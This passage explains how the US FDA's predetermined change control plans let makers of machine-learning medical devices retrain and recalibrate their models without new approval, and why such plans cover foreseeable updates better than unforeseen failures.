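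Monitoring helps little if the maker can't act on the results, and in the United States a medical device may need new approval after a significant change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device, describing the intended changes, how the maker will retrain and test the model for each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed procedure. This suits recalibration and retraining on data from new patients, which a maker can describe years ahead. It is less useful for failures on inputs that nobody foresaw, since the plan is unlikely to cover the repair.
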